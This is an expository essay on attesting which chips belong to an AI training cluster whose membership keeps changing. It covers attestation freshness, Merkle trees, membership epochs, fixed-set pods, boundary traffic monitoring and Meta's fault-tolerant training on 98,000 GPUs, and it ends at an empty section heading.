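# Attesting a Training Cluster Whose Membership Changes

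## Changing clusters and what an attestation says about them

Companies train large AI models on clusters of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), connected by a fast network. The largest clusters hold 100,000 chips or more. Some proposals for governing AI need an outsider, such as a regulator or a treaty partner, to be able to tell which chips took part in a training run. The usual tool is attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and state that a remote party can check.

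Suppose that at noon a regulator receives a signed list of the 10,000 chips in a cluster, and every signature is valid. At one o'clock a server with eight of those chips dies, and the operator swaps in a spare. The list is still good evidence that 10,000 chips with known keys existed at noon and that each signed its own entry. But it no longer describes the cluster accurately, because eight of the listed chips have stopped and eight others are training the model in their place. An error of one server hardly matters. The larger problem is that the regulator can't tell from the list alone whether the server really died or the operator falsely reported it dead and is using it for a second, undeclared run.

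Repairs of this kind are constant in a big cluster. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a paper mostly by engineers at Meta, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes at that scale. If a list of devices took an hour to collect and check, about three more failures would occur in that time. An outsider would care whether the list is complete because, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, an operator who can omit devices can report some of its training and conceal the rest. They add that any workable scheme has to allow for swapping units, but they leave open whether the set of permitted chips can be updated securely when hardware breaks.

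### How a training run is divided

Engineers split a large training run in three ways at once. *Parallelism Strategy Chaining for Fast Training Convergence* (Kang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer of the model among several GPUs, here four, which must keep combining their partial results. Pipeline parallelism cuts the model into consecutive stages, here also four, and puts each stage on different GPUs. Together, these 16 GPUs hold one full copy of the model, called a replica. Data parallelism adds more replicas, here one, and gives each replica its own share of the training data, for a total of 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 GPUs.

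In each training step, every replica processes its share of a batch of data and computes gradients, the numbers the training software uses to adjust each parameter of the model. The replicas then exchange and sum their gradients, so that all copies make the same update and stay identical. Other traffic stays inside a replica. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how intermediate results pass from one pipeline stage to the next and how GPUs that share a layer redistribute pieces of it among themselves. The GPUs also periodically write a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state from which training can restart. In Meta's system, a step takes about 20 seconds and the GPUs write a checkpoint every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour.

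This arrangement complicates any list of members. Each GPU in a replica holds a piece of the model that its neighbors need, so the replica cannot continue if one fails. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes one such system, in which a coordinator identifies the affected group, that group shuts down, and the remaining replicas continue at reduced size. A replica in Meta's largest runs has thousands of GPUs, so one failed GPU can take thousands of healthy ones out of the run for some minutes. It is not obvious whether the healthy GPUs still count as members while they wait.

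The division of work can also change while the machines stay the same, and even a correct list of members doesn't record it. Training that continues while the number or assignment of machines changes is called elastic training. Kang and colleagues built a training method that changes the parallelism and batch size during a run, because they found that no single configuration stayed best. In a test on four GPUs, the best configuration changed three times.

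### Attestation and freshness

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body for internet protocols, published it as RFC 9334. An attester, usually a device, produces evidence, which is a set of claims about itself, such as which firmware it has loaded. A verifier appraises the evidence against a policy and issues an attestation result. A relying party uses that result to make a decision, such as whether to let the device onto a network. One organization may hold several roles. In the noon example, the chips are attesters and the regulator is both verifier and relying party, though under a treaty a technical agency might appraise the evidence and governments might rely on the result. From here on, "outside verifier" means any party that checks claims about the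 cluster but does not run it, whichever role it holds.

Evidence is useful because it is signed with a key that only the device has. In the arrangement that O'Gara and colleagues describe for AI chips, the chip generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one inside and signs its measurements with it. Anyone with the public key can check the signature. The manufacturer can vouch for the public key in a certificate, one form of what RFC 9334 calls an endorsement. The certificate establishes that the chip is genuine, but not that it belongs where it is. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that may want only the office laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same maker. Likewise, a spare GPU can be genuine even if the operator never declared it.

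Attesting a training cluster is also difficult because the party under suspicion owns the hardware and controls the building. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases a device's owner must be unable to extract or modify its keys. But *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020), a literature review that deals mainly with small connected devices, reports that protocols typically disregard physical attackers because a protocol cannot feasibly defend against them. A scheme from that literature may keep track of a changing cluster's membership and still depend on chips that resist tampering by their owner.

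RFC 9334 covers groups of machines, using the example of a large router with many slots, each of which is an attester. One main slot, the lead attester, gathers evidence from the others, adds its own evidence about the layout of the whole router, and sends everything to the verifier. A cluster could work the same way, with its membership list as the evidence about layout. However, the architecture specifies no wire protocol, and the router example does not involve failures as frequent as a cluster's, which can occur every 18 minutes.

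A signed statement can be accurate when signed but out of date when checked, so attestation needs some proof of freshness. In the common exchange, as Banks and colleagues describe it, the verifier generates a random challenge, often called a nonce, and sends it to the device. The device computes a proof of its state that incorporates the nonce, and the verifier validates that proof. An attacker cannot reuse a recorded answer because it contains an old nonce. Nonces are still the common method, according to Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*.

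No nonce rules out a change that comes later. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence. All a verifier can do is choose a threshold and reject anything older:

$$t_{\text{appraisal}} - t_{\text{nonce sent}} < \text{threshold}$$

With a threshold of one minute, the noon list would have gone stale at 12:01, well before the server died. The regulator could ask again every minute, but 10,000 fresh answers show only that each of those chips is running and in an acceptable state. They do not show that the chips are all working on the same run, or rule out another 500 working alongside them.

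### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes in the case of the widely used SHA-256. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, gives the hash of the text EPOCH_BELL, which has 64 hexadecimal characters and begins BF4EE914. Changing one letter of the text would produce a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so an operator who hands over the hash of a list has committed to that exact list without revealing it.

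A digital signature on such a hash proves that whoever controls the private key signed exactly those bytes. It doesn't prove that the data is true or that the signer hasn't signed a conflicting version for someone else. An operator could give a regulator and a treaty partner two histories of its cluster that match up to some date and then differ. This is called a fork, and both signatures would be valid. To detect it, the two recipients have to compare what they received or insist that the operator publish its history in one place they both use.

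A Merkle tree is a way to commit to a long list and later prove single entries. Take four devices and hash the entry of each, giving $h_1$ to $h_4$. Then hash the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains:

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. To prove that device 3 is on the list, the operator supplies its entry, $h_4$ and $H(h_1 \| h_2)$. The verifier recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one. Doubling the length of the list adds one hash to the proof. For 98,000 devices, the size of Meta's largest test, a proof needs at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, while the hashed entries alone would fill about 3.1 megabytes. Replacing one device changes one leaf and the 17 hashes above it. The verifier cannot use the tree to detect a chip that the operator never listed.

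The same functions can link lists over time. If each new record contains the hash of the record before it, nobody can alter an old record without breaking the link that follows.

### Views and epochs

Computer scientists have kept lists of changing groups since at least the 1980s, mainly for services that have to survive the loss of a machine. *Group Communication Specifications* (Vitenberg, Keidar and colleagues, 1999) surveys more than thirty specifications of such systems. The core of each system is a membership service, which keeps a list of the processes that are currently active and connected and reports the list whenever it changes. The survey calls the reported list a view. For a cluster, a membership view is the list of devices that count as part of the cluster or training run at a given moment. A view change is the step from one view to the next, when devices join, leave or replace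 others, and a membership epoch is the interval during which one view holds.

A membership view could list either the chips active in the current step or all the chips assigned to the run. When one chip in Meta's system dies and its replica goes offline, the view of active chips loses thousands of entries and regains most of them minutes later, while the view of assigned chips changes by a single server.

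Numbering the views brings some useful rules with it. In *An Analysis of a Virtually Synchronous Protocol* (2015) the count starts at view 0, and each view follows from the previous one by the addition or removal of one process. A process that leaves never rejoins; if someone restarts it, it enters as a new one. *Nerio* (2011) ties each numbered epoch to its own set of processes and allows at most one epoch to run at a time, after all earlier ones have ended. For a cluster, rules like these would mean that a repaired server comes back as a new entry, and that two versions of the membership are never current together. Liskov and Cowling, in *Viewstamped Replication Revisited*, use the epoch number as a filter: machines discard any message from an earlier epoch and inform the sender of the later one. (Their own "view change" is something else, the choice of a new leader within the same group.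 They call a change of members a reconfiguration.)

None of this transfers to an outside verifier as it stands. Vitenberg and colleagues assume that no process behaves maliciously, and Liskov and Cowling assume that machines fail only by crashing. Those assumptions are reasonable for an operator tracking its own machines. Meta's training software already uses a service of this kind to determine which replicas are healthy at each step. The operator has good reason to want the result to be correct, but it may have less reason to give a verifier the same result.

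Below, "epoch" means a membership epoch unless otherwise stated. The word also has other meanings in related work. In machine learning, an epoch is one full pass over the training data. In RFC 9334, it is the point in time at which a device produced its evidence, and an epoch ID is a label that a distributor sends out periodically so that devices without a trustworthy clock can show roughly when they signed. The *Epoch Markers* draft develops these labels into something like clock ticks, sent over the internet by a source called the Epoch Bell. The ticks mark freshness, so a membership epoch may contain many of them or none.

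### Four answers and three questions

There are four candidates for what an attestation should certify when the membership will change before anyone has finished checking it:

- Certify a fixed set. An authority approves particular chips, which may connect at high speed only with one another, and the spare server stays out until someone with the power to do so admits it.
- Certify a registered pool. The operator registers every device that may take part, spares included, so the one o'clock swap needs no new certificate, but the regulator does not learn which devices were active.
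- Certify a sequence of views. Every epoch gets a signed record that links to the one before, and the swap closes one epoch and opens the next.
- Watch the cluster's boundary and ignore its members. The verifier monitors what passes in and out, and a swap between machines already inside is the operator's own business.

These can be combined. A registered pool, for instance, could limit which devices may appear in a sequence of views.

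Good versions differ from bad ones in who records a change, who signs it, and what an outsider can check. When a spare replaces the dead server, recording the change looks easy, because the software that assigned the spare already has the time and the identities of both machines. The spare can sign a statement that it has joined, backed by a fresh nonce and a manufacturer's certificate, but someone else has to sign the statement that the dead server has left. If only the operator signs it, an outsider who checks the signature learns only that the operator reported a failure. The regulator could ask to see the broken chips or keep challenging their old keys, although a chip that does not answer may be in use somewhere else.

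## The fixed-set proposal and monitoring a cluster's boundary

The most direct way to keep a list of chips accurate is to stop the cluster from changing. In the RAND working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) looked for technical features that would let the United States exempt some powerful AI chips from its export controls. One such feature is the fixed set, which O'Gara and colleagues describe as a pod of chips, each authorized in advance to connect only with the others in the pod. Data moves fast inside the pod but very slowly in or out, so a buyer could use one pod for modest work but would struggle to combine many pods for a large training run. A later policy proposal, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, lists selling chips in fixed sets as one possible way to enforce export rules.

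The pod would rely on a root of trust, a protected component that holds keys and checks the other parts. Chips would test for unauthorized changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they found any. This helps an outside verifier because a certificate listing the pod's chips on the day it ships would still be a correct list, years later, of the chips allowed to work together at high speed, though it would not show how many still do.

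O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser scheme, the adjustable cap. Each chip carries a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Each chip also enforces a limit on how many others it may communicate with. Only a trusted party, such as a regulator, can change the limit, and if it is lowered, the chips reduce their connections. The cap restricts the number of chips but lets the operator choose which ones.

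Deciding what would do the counting is harder. Cluster management software has a record of the whole layout, but the operator runs that software and could tamper with it. A server's processor can detect only its own network interfaces, and a switch can detect only the devices plugged into it. Limiting the number of partners each chip has wouldn't cap the cluster's size. In one common way of summing gradients, the chips form a ring and each exchanges data with two neighbors, so the ring can grow to any length without any chip exceeding a cap of ten. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic between chips and rationing the keys, an approach that the FlexHEG proposals develop further.

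### One failed chip under each scheme

Scher and Thiergart, whose bandwidth limits are discussed below, use a pod of 128 chips as their example because Meta used groups of that size to hold one replica of its Llama 3.1 405B model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Meta's training logs, which record 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips has a failure every 16 days, or about 22 a year. The figures below assume the worst case, in which every failure is permanent, although a technician can fix some without replacing a chip.

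If one chip dies in a pod that is a strict fixed set, the operator can continue without replacing it. The replica needed all 128 chips, so training stops until the software reloads a checkpoint and divides the model among fewer of them, perhaps 120 if the operator retires the whole server of eight. Nobody has to sign anything, and the original certificate still holds as an upper limit. But the pod keeps shrinking, and it would lose about a sixth of its chips in a year even if a dead chip never made its working neighbors unusable.

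The manufacturer could instead seal spares into the pod and put their keys on the list from the start. The pod would need about 30 spares for a 95% chance of keeping 128 chips running for a year, assuming that failures are independent and that spares don't fail while switched off. That adds almost a quarter to the number of chips. An operator could also commit fraud by cutting the power to a healthy chip, waiting for a spare to take over, and then turning the first chip back on. To prevent this, the pod would have to retire a chip irreversibly, for instance by erasing its key, before activating a spare.

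Keeping spare units inside a closed group of chips is ordinary engineering. Google Cloud describes a pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips, made of 144 blocks of 64 joined by optical switches, and a large job can use several blocks. An operator who ran a job on 140 blocks would have 256 chips in reserve. But Google doesn't need a seal that holds against its own staff. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as with the safeguards that nuclear inspectors use. That standard would make sealed spares easier to build, but someone would have to inspect the seals in person.

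The remaining option is to let an authority change the list. A replacement would go roughly like this:

1. The operator reports that a chip has died and names a spare.
2. The authority checks the spare's certificate and decides whether to believe the report, perhaps after asking for the dead chip.
3. The authority signs a new list, with a higher version number, that drops one key and adds another.
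4. The 127 surviving chips and the spare install the new list and from then on reject any older one.

The proposal is weakest at handling chips that leave the cluster. If a server of eight chips goes out of service in one step, its chips never receive the new list. Their old list still names all eight as permitted partners, so they can go on working together somewhere else. The authority could recover the hardware or issue lists that expire, but an expiring list also stops a compliant pod whenever a renewal is late. Failures would also be too frequent for any authority to investigate each one. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 48 a day at the rate above, and more at the rate Meta reported for its largest run, so software would probably approve most replacements based only on the operator's report.

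O'Gara and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can change a list or a cap remotely after manufacture without giving a moderately well-funded operator an easy way around it. They think repairs may be especially hard to handle in a fixed set.

The adjustable cap handles the same failure with a simpler procedure. The dead chip goes silent, its partners drop it, and a spare with a valid identity takes the free place under the cap. The regulator doesn't have to act and doesn't learn of the replacement. The difficulty is deciding how long a chip must be silent before it stops counting toward the cap. If the wait is one minute, a chip can work with one set of partners now and another set a minute later, so a cap of 128 no longer limits the cluster to 128 chips. If the wait is a day, every honest repair leaves the pod below full size for a day.

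Both schemes also share a weakness unrelated to repairs. Replicas need to exchange only gradients, so, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, an attacker could bridge supposedly separate pods by compromising a few devices and leaving all the other chips untouched. Even a perfect list of each pod's members would not reveal the bridge, though the traffic leaving the pod might.

### Limiting what crosses the boundary

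Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work out how narrow a pod's outside connection would have to be. Their case is a data center whose operator claims to be doing only inference, which means running finished models. Inference needs text to pass in and out of the pod, in units called tokens. Training across pods needs gradients, one for each parameter of the model, and those take up far more space. For Llama 3.1 405B, with a training step every 6.2 seconds, each pod would have to send and receive

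$$\frac{405 \times 10^{9}\ \text{gradients} \times 2\ \text{bytes}}{6.2\ \text{s}} \approx 131\ \text{GB/s}.$$

Inference, at Meta's reported speed of 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 GPUs and 17 bits per token, needs only

$$\frac{5{,}000\ \text{tokens/s}}{16\ \text{GPUs}} \times 128\ \text{GPUs} \times \frac{17}{8}\ \text{bytes} \approx 85\ \text{KB/s}.$$

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Newer training methods narrow the gap by letting pods train separately for many steps and compress what they exchange. Scher and Thiergart assume that exchanges are 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller, which lowers the training requirement to 13.1 MB/s. They then suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second, or 125 KB/s. Inference fits within this limit, but training across pods would run about 100 times slower than without it. They offer this limit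 as an illustration, and it depends heavily on their guesses about compression and frequency.

At 1 megabit per second, loading the model into the pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that periodically opens a fast connection, for example once every 48 hours. An operator could also use that window to exchange gradients, but almost 28,000 training steps would pass between windows, and the experiments they cite tested gaps of at most 500 steps. Repairs would tend to happen in the same window, because a replacement chip needs its share of the model, about 6.3 GB if the pod holds one copy, and fetching it over the slow link would take 14 hours. An inspector present during the window could also watch chips being replaced.

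A limit like this needs no new chips and no access to the operator's code. Ansari reports an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. But the limit requires physical control of the pod. Scher and Thiergart say a link of 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for distributed training, so they suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Because the limit depends on networking equipment, a government that left the treaty could remove it quickly.

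Under the fixed-set proposal, the verifier does not need to track which chips are in a pod. It needs to know that the pod holds no more than 128 chips and has no outside connection except the restricted one, and replacing a chip with another of the same kind changes neither fact. The method does not suit a cluster that is allowed to train on 100,000 chips, because its pods have to exchange gradients at full speed. For such a cluster, the boundary has to move to the edge of the data center, and the verifier has to both restrict and examine the traffic that crosses it.

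### Recording what crosses the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues propose to do this with a device on every link between a data center and the outside world. They build on two earlier reports. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, included network taps among six layers of verification, and Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, proposed digital perimeters that commit an operator to a record of a cluster's traffic. In the new design, outgoing data goes through these steps:

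1. The device overwrites parts of each packet's header in which the operator could hide a message, such as port numbers. Where it needs random values, the operator and the verifier each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between packets carry no information.
3. A processor hashes the contents and sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the verifier over a separate optical fiber.
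4. A passive splitter on that fiber gives the operator a copy of the light signal. The operator can then confirm that no secrets are leaking to the verifier.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. For each one, the operator must deliver the original data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks that the result has the same hash.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied, because each can observe what the other's equipment sends. The verifier also needs to check only a sample. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks will catch at least one false record with a probability of 96%:

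$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{3200} \approx 0.96$$

Storage looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that for 100,000 GPUs answering customers at full speed, with each outgoing token hashed separately, the verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator would store 1,260 petabytes of original data. They estimate that the operator's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. Hashing larger groups of packets would cut the verifier's storage by orders of magnitude.

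Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They argue that engineering can close the gap, since other researchers have already cleaned packet headers at 100 gigabits per second and stock exchanges use similar hardware to timestamp trades. This is a reasonable argument that the device could be fast enough, but it isn't evidence that the complete system would withstand a determined operator, and they call for specialists to attack it.

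The design makes two large assumptions. The first is that all data passes through the device, which requires physical monitoring of the whole site, a problem Cankaya and colleagues don't try to solve. The second is that most outgoing traffic consists of a model's answers to customers. Even then, some information can escape, because rerunning a model does not always give exactly the same words and the verifier must tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide 0.1 bits in each token. Across 200,000 busy GPUs, that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

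A training cluster, by contrast, sends out few answers, but it may occasionally send out a checkpoint, which for Llama 3.1 405B is at least 810 GB. An operator could hide data in the last digits of the checkpoint's numbers. To rule that out, the verifier would have to rerun part of the training and get exactly the same result.

### What the boundary reveals about membership

Suppose the regulator in the noon example had relied on such a device instead of a list. When the server dies and the operator swaps in a spare, the boundary record is unaffected, so nobody has to certify the spare or sign for the dead server's departure. If the operator had lied and put the "dead" server to work on an undeclared run inside the building, the results would still have to leave the building. With 10,000 GPUs, the hidden channel would carry at most 2 megabits per second, and sending out a one-terabyte model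 at that rate would take about 46 days.

However, the regulator would not learn how many chips are inside. Cankaya and colleagues reason that if enough of the declared work checks out, the cluster could not have had the time or spare capacity for anything else. That inference requires knowing the cluster's capacity. If 500 undeclared chips sat beside the 10,000 declared ones, every hash would still match, and the 500 could train a model undisturbed as long as its weights stayed in the building. Cankaya and colleagues leave detecting undeclared chips out of scope, so the verifier needs a count of the chips from another source, though it does not need to identify each one. Scher and Thiergart's low-tech answer is to have inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.

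Monitoring the boundary also reveals little about failures. From outside, a failure appears only as an answer that breaks off or never arrives. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and they worry that an operator could fake some and send information through the choice of where each answer stops. This would leak very little, around 1,000 bits a day. But in one of their remedies, the device inserts false failures that outsiders cannot tell from real ones, and a verifier who used it could no longer compare the traffic record with the operator's repair log.

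Repairs cause a more serious problem because broken hardware eventually has to leave the building. A server sent out for repair could carry a one-terabyte model on a single drive, bypassing the network device. Inspectors would have to erase or keep the storage in everything that leaves and count everything that comes in. A verifier who began by ignoring the cluster's members would therefore still need a log of changes, kept by inspectors at the loading dock rather than by the operator in its training software. That log could show the total number of chips on the site, but not which of them took part in a given run.

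### Runs that span several clusters

A boundary around one data center, or a list of its chips, is useful only if the training run stays inside. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who spreads a run over many small sites connected by ordinary 100-megabit-per-second broadband. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and then the sites exchange compressed updates. In one configuration, 101 sites with 16 chips each match the estimated training compute of GPT-4 within two years, even after adjusting for the inefficiency of distributed training. The resulting model would be worse than the same compute could produce at a single location, because each site has too little memory for a model of the ideal size. The simulation also extrapolates far beyond the largest published run that used this method, Covenant-72B,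 which had about one forty-fourth of the compute.

Smaller or less scattered runs can also cause trouble for a membership record. Each of the 101 sites could keep a complete and accurate list of its 16 chips, and no single list would describe the whole run. Membership would also change on two levels, since a chip can drop out of a site and a whole site can drop out of the run while the others continue. O'Gara and colleagues expect that establishing how many clusters belong to a run will be even harder than finding the edges of one cluster. A developer who openly trained across several sites could help by recording which sites took part and when, with a link to each site's own list of chips.

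## Meta's fault-tolerant training on 98,000 GPUs

Membership can also change within a single large cluster, at the level of the GPU or the replica. In Meta's full-scale test, Salpekar and colleagues ran a training job on about 98,000 GPUs in four buildings, arranged as 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. Each replica stayed within one building because messages between buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Only gradients crossed between buildings. To monitor this cluster's boundary, a verifier would have to enclose all four buildings and the links between them.

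Meta's engineers built Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism (FT-HSDP) to keep training going during repairs, not to satisfy an outsider. But they timed most stages of a view change, and those times indicate how fast an attestation scheme would have to work.

### Why machines leave

The detailed failure data come from a smaller, recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 678 unexpected interruptions:

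| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU main memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal bus (PCIe) | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bug | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating-system kernel fault | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboot | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
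| Network switch or cable | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drive | 30 | 4.4% |
| GPU on-chip memory | 8 | 1.2% |
| Unknown | 7 | 1.0% |
| Server memory | 2 | 0.3% |
| Server cooling | 2 | 0.3% |
| GPU thermal interface and sensor | 1 | 0.2% |

This job averaged 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, that rate would mean one interruption about every 50 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues separately estimate one every 18 minutes at that scale, which they attribute to their production data without showing the calculation. Their efficiency results depend on the 18-minute estimate, so the calculations below use it too.

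A membership record would have to handle several kinds of departure. Kernel faults usually cleared after a reboot, so the same server could return with the same chips and keys. Servers with failing drives or faulty GPU connections had to leave. The hardest cases were the 37 interruptions from numerical errors, which engineers traced to only seven servers after investigations lasting hours to days. Until then, those servers had counted as healthy members while producing wrong numbers. Attesting their firmware would not have exposed them, because a chip with correct firmware and a valid key can still calculate incorrectly.

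To find such servers, Meta's engineers wrote a deterministic version of the training software, which gives the same numbers every time it runs on the same data. They run it on single servers and compare the resulting checkpoints. An outside verifier checking a training run by repeating part of it would also need the training to be deterministic. However, Meta's version runs on one server at a time and switches off some faster routines, so it is only weak evidence that anyone could exactly reproduce a step on 98,000 GPUs.

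Another of Meta's tools could help outsiders confirm that a server has failed. Every 5 to 20 seconds it collects traces from all GPUs and works out which one the others are waiting for. Engineers tested it by causing about 1,500 failures in jobs of several hundred GPUs, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. If the remaining GPUs signed their traces, an outsider would have evidence from many devices that a particular one had stopped responding, rather than a single report from the operator. That would help against a forged failure report but not much against a staged failure, because a healthy chip that the operator disconnects on purpose also stops responding.

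### What a failure costs

Most large training systems are fully synchronous, so if one GPU fails, every GPU stops and goes back to the last checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart at 100,000 GPUs takes up to ten minutes. Finding replacement GPUs can take five of those minutes if the operator has none in reserve. Connecting the GPUs to one another took about 200 seconds at 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds at 16,000. The first training step after a restart is also slow because the software has to load data and compile code. With a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute stall each time, the cluster trains for only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time.

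Meta could not simply drop the failed machines and continue, because its earlier method divided the model among all the workers without keeping a second copy. The switch to full replicas, which *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* describes, removed that obstacle. Repairing a replica in FT-HSDP still takes ten minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues put the time during which the whole run stalls at three minutes. For the other seven minutes, 11 of the 12 replicas keep training. The effective training time is then

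$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%.$$

(The formula in the paper has 11/18 instead of 11/12, apparently a misprint, since that would give 68%.)

The three-minute figure is partly a projection. When the engineers killed a replica in the full-scale test, the others took about three minutes to detect the failure, handle it and repeat the interrupted step. When the replica returned, it delayed the run by about another 100 seconds. The two delays total 4 minutes and 40 seconds, which by the same formula would mean an effective training time of about 72%. But a software bug and a mechanism that smooths sudden changes in power use caused 90 seconds of the first delay, and neither had much to do with the design. The engineers fixed the bug and worked around the power problem, which should bring the total to just over three minutes. They had not been able to repeat the test because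 100,000 GPUs were not available.

Even at 72%, the gain over synchronous training is large enough that an operator would be reluctant to give it up. Frequent membership changes also seem to do the model little harm. Salpekar and colleagues trained models with three billion active parameters on 256 GPUs and killed up to three replicas at a time, in some cases for 4,000 steps. Training progress fluctuated, but the final results were indistinguishable from those of an uninterrupted run. They acknowledge that these experiments were much smaller, since nobody can afford to repeat such comparisons on 100,000 GPUs. Still, the evidence gives no reason to expect operators to return to a fixed membership for the sake of quality.

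### One failure from start to finish

Suppose a GPU in replica 0 fails during step 99 of a run with 12 replicas. Each GPU exchanges gradients with the GPUs in the same position in the other replicas, so the failed GPU has 11 partners.

1. The partners wait for data that never comes. After 60 seconds, three times the length of a normal step, their software treats the GPU as failed.
2. Each surviving replica has a lead GPU, whose software checks whether every GPU in the replica has finished exchanging gradients. If all have, the lead tells them to update the model and go on to step 100. If any has not, they discard their gradients and try step 99 again. No GPU changes its part of the model before this check, so there is nothing to undo.
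3. The leads report their next step number to a consensus service, software that gives all of them the same answer about which replicas are healthy. The GPUs drop their connections to replica 0 and connect to the remaining partners.
4. The 11 healthy replicas continue. Meanwhile the system finds a replacement for the failed hardware, restarts all 8,192 GPUs of replica 0 and connects them to one another.
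5. About seven minutes of training later, at the start of step 120, replica 0 reports in. Its step number is lower than the others', so its GPUs copy the state of the model at the end of step 119 from GPUs in healthy replicas, which are already training step 120.
6. At the end of step 120, the healthy replicas send their gradients and replica 0 sends zeros. From step 121 onward, it trains normally.

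The zeros solve an awkward problem. In most replicated systems, a machine that has fallen behind must carry out all the work it missed, while the others keep adding more. In training, the replicas only need to start from the same parameters $w$ and apply the same sum of gradients $g$:

$$w_{120} = \text{update}\big(w_{119},\; 0 + g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_{11}\big)$$

The zero from replica 0 leaves the sum unchanged, so all 12 replicas end up with the same model even though one of them processed no data. The healthy replicas rarely wait, because copying the model usually takes less time than a training step.

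This procedure leaves the list of members slightly wrong for a short time when a GPU joins or leaves. The official view still includes a GPU for at least a minute after it fails. If the record gives only the time of the view change, that time will be later than when the chip stopped, so an outsider could not use the record to account for every minute of a chip's time.

### Members that do no training

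In step 120, the 8,192 GPUs of replica 0 are on the list, in contact with the other replicas, and applying the same update. They are members by any ordinary test, but they have contributed no training. A verifier who estimated the run's computing power by multiplying members by steps would still count them.

For an honest operator, the error is tiny. One failure every 18 minutes means 80 returns a day, each of which adds one idle step for one replica, or about 0.2% of the total. A dishonest operator could exploit it much more, because membership doesn't show whether a replica that may send zeros for one step also sent them for the next thousand. Its GPUs could spend most of their time on an undeclared run and still appear in every view.

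A record of contributions would therefore have to accompany the record of members. FT-HSDP already keeps a similar record. At every step, it writes a small file with each GPU's position in the training data, so that a failed replica can resume exactly where it stopped. If a GPU's position never advanced, that would show that it was reported as training on data it never processed. The operator could falsify the file, but a verifier could compare it with the membership record and ask to repeat some of the declared work.

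To repeat a step, the verifier would need the membership record as well. Losing one replica of 12 reduces the amount of data in a step by a twelfth. Salpekar and colleagues recommend reducing the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, in proportion to the square root of the share of healthy replicas. With 11 of 12 healthy, the factor is

$$\sqrt{\frac{11}{12}} \approx 0.96.$$

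A step declared with 12 replicas but trained with 11 would thus give different parameters. This could become a useful check on the list of members if someone found a way to reproduce such large steps exactly.

In newer systems, a membership list may reveal less about which machines did which work. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues) proposes giving several groups of machines overlapping shares of the data, so that the run can make up for a failed machine by reordering the work of the others. The membership list would then show one machine fewer, but not which machines had taken over its data.

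### When replicas disagree about a step

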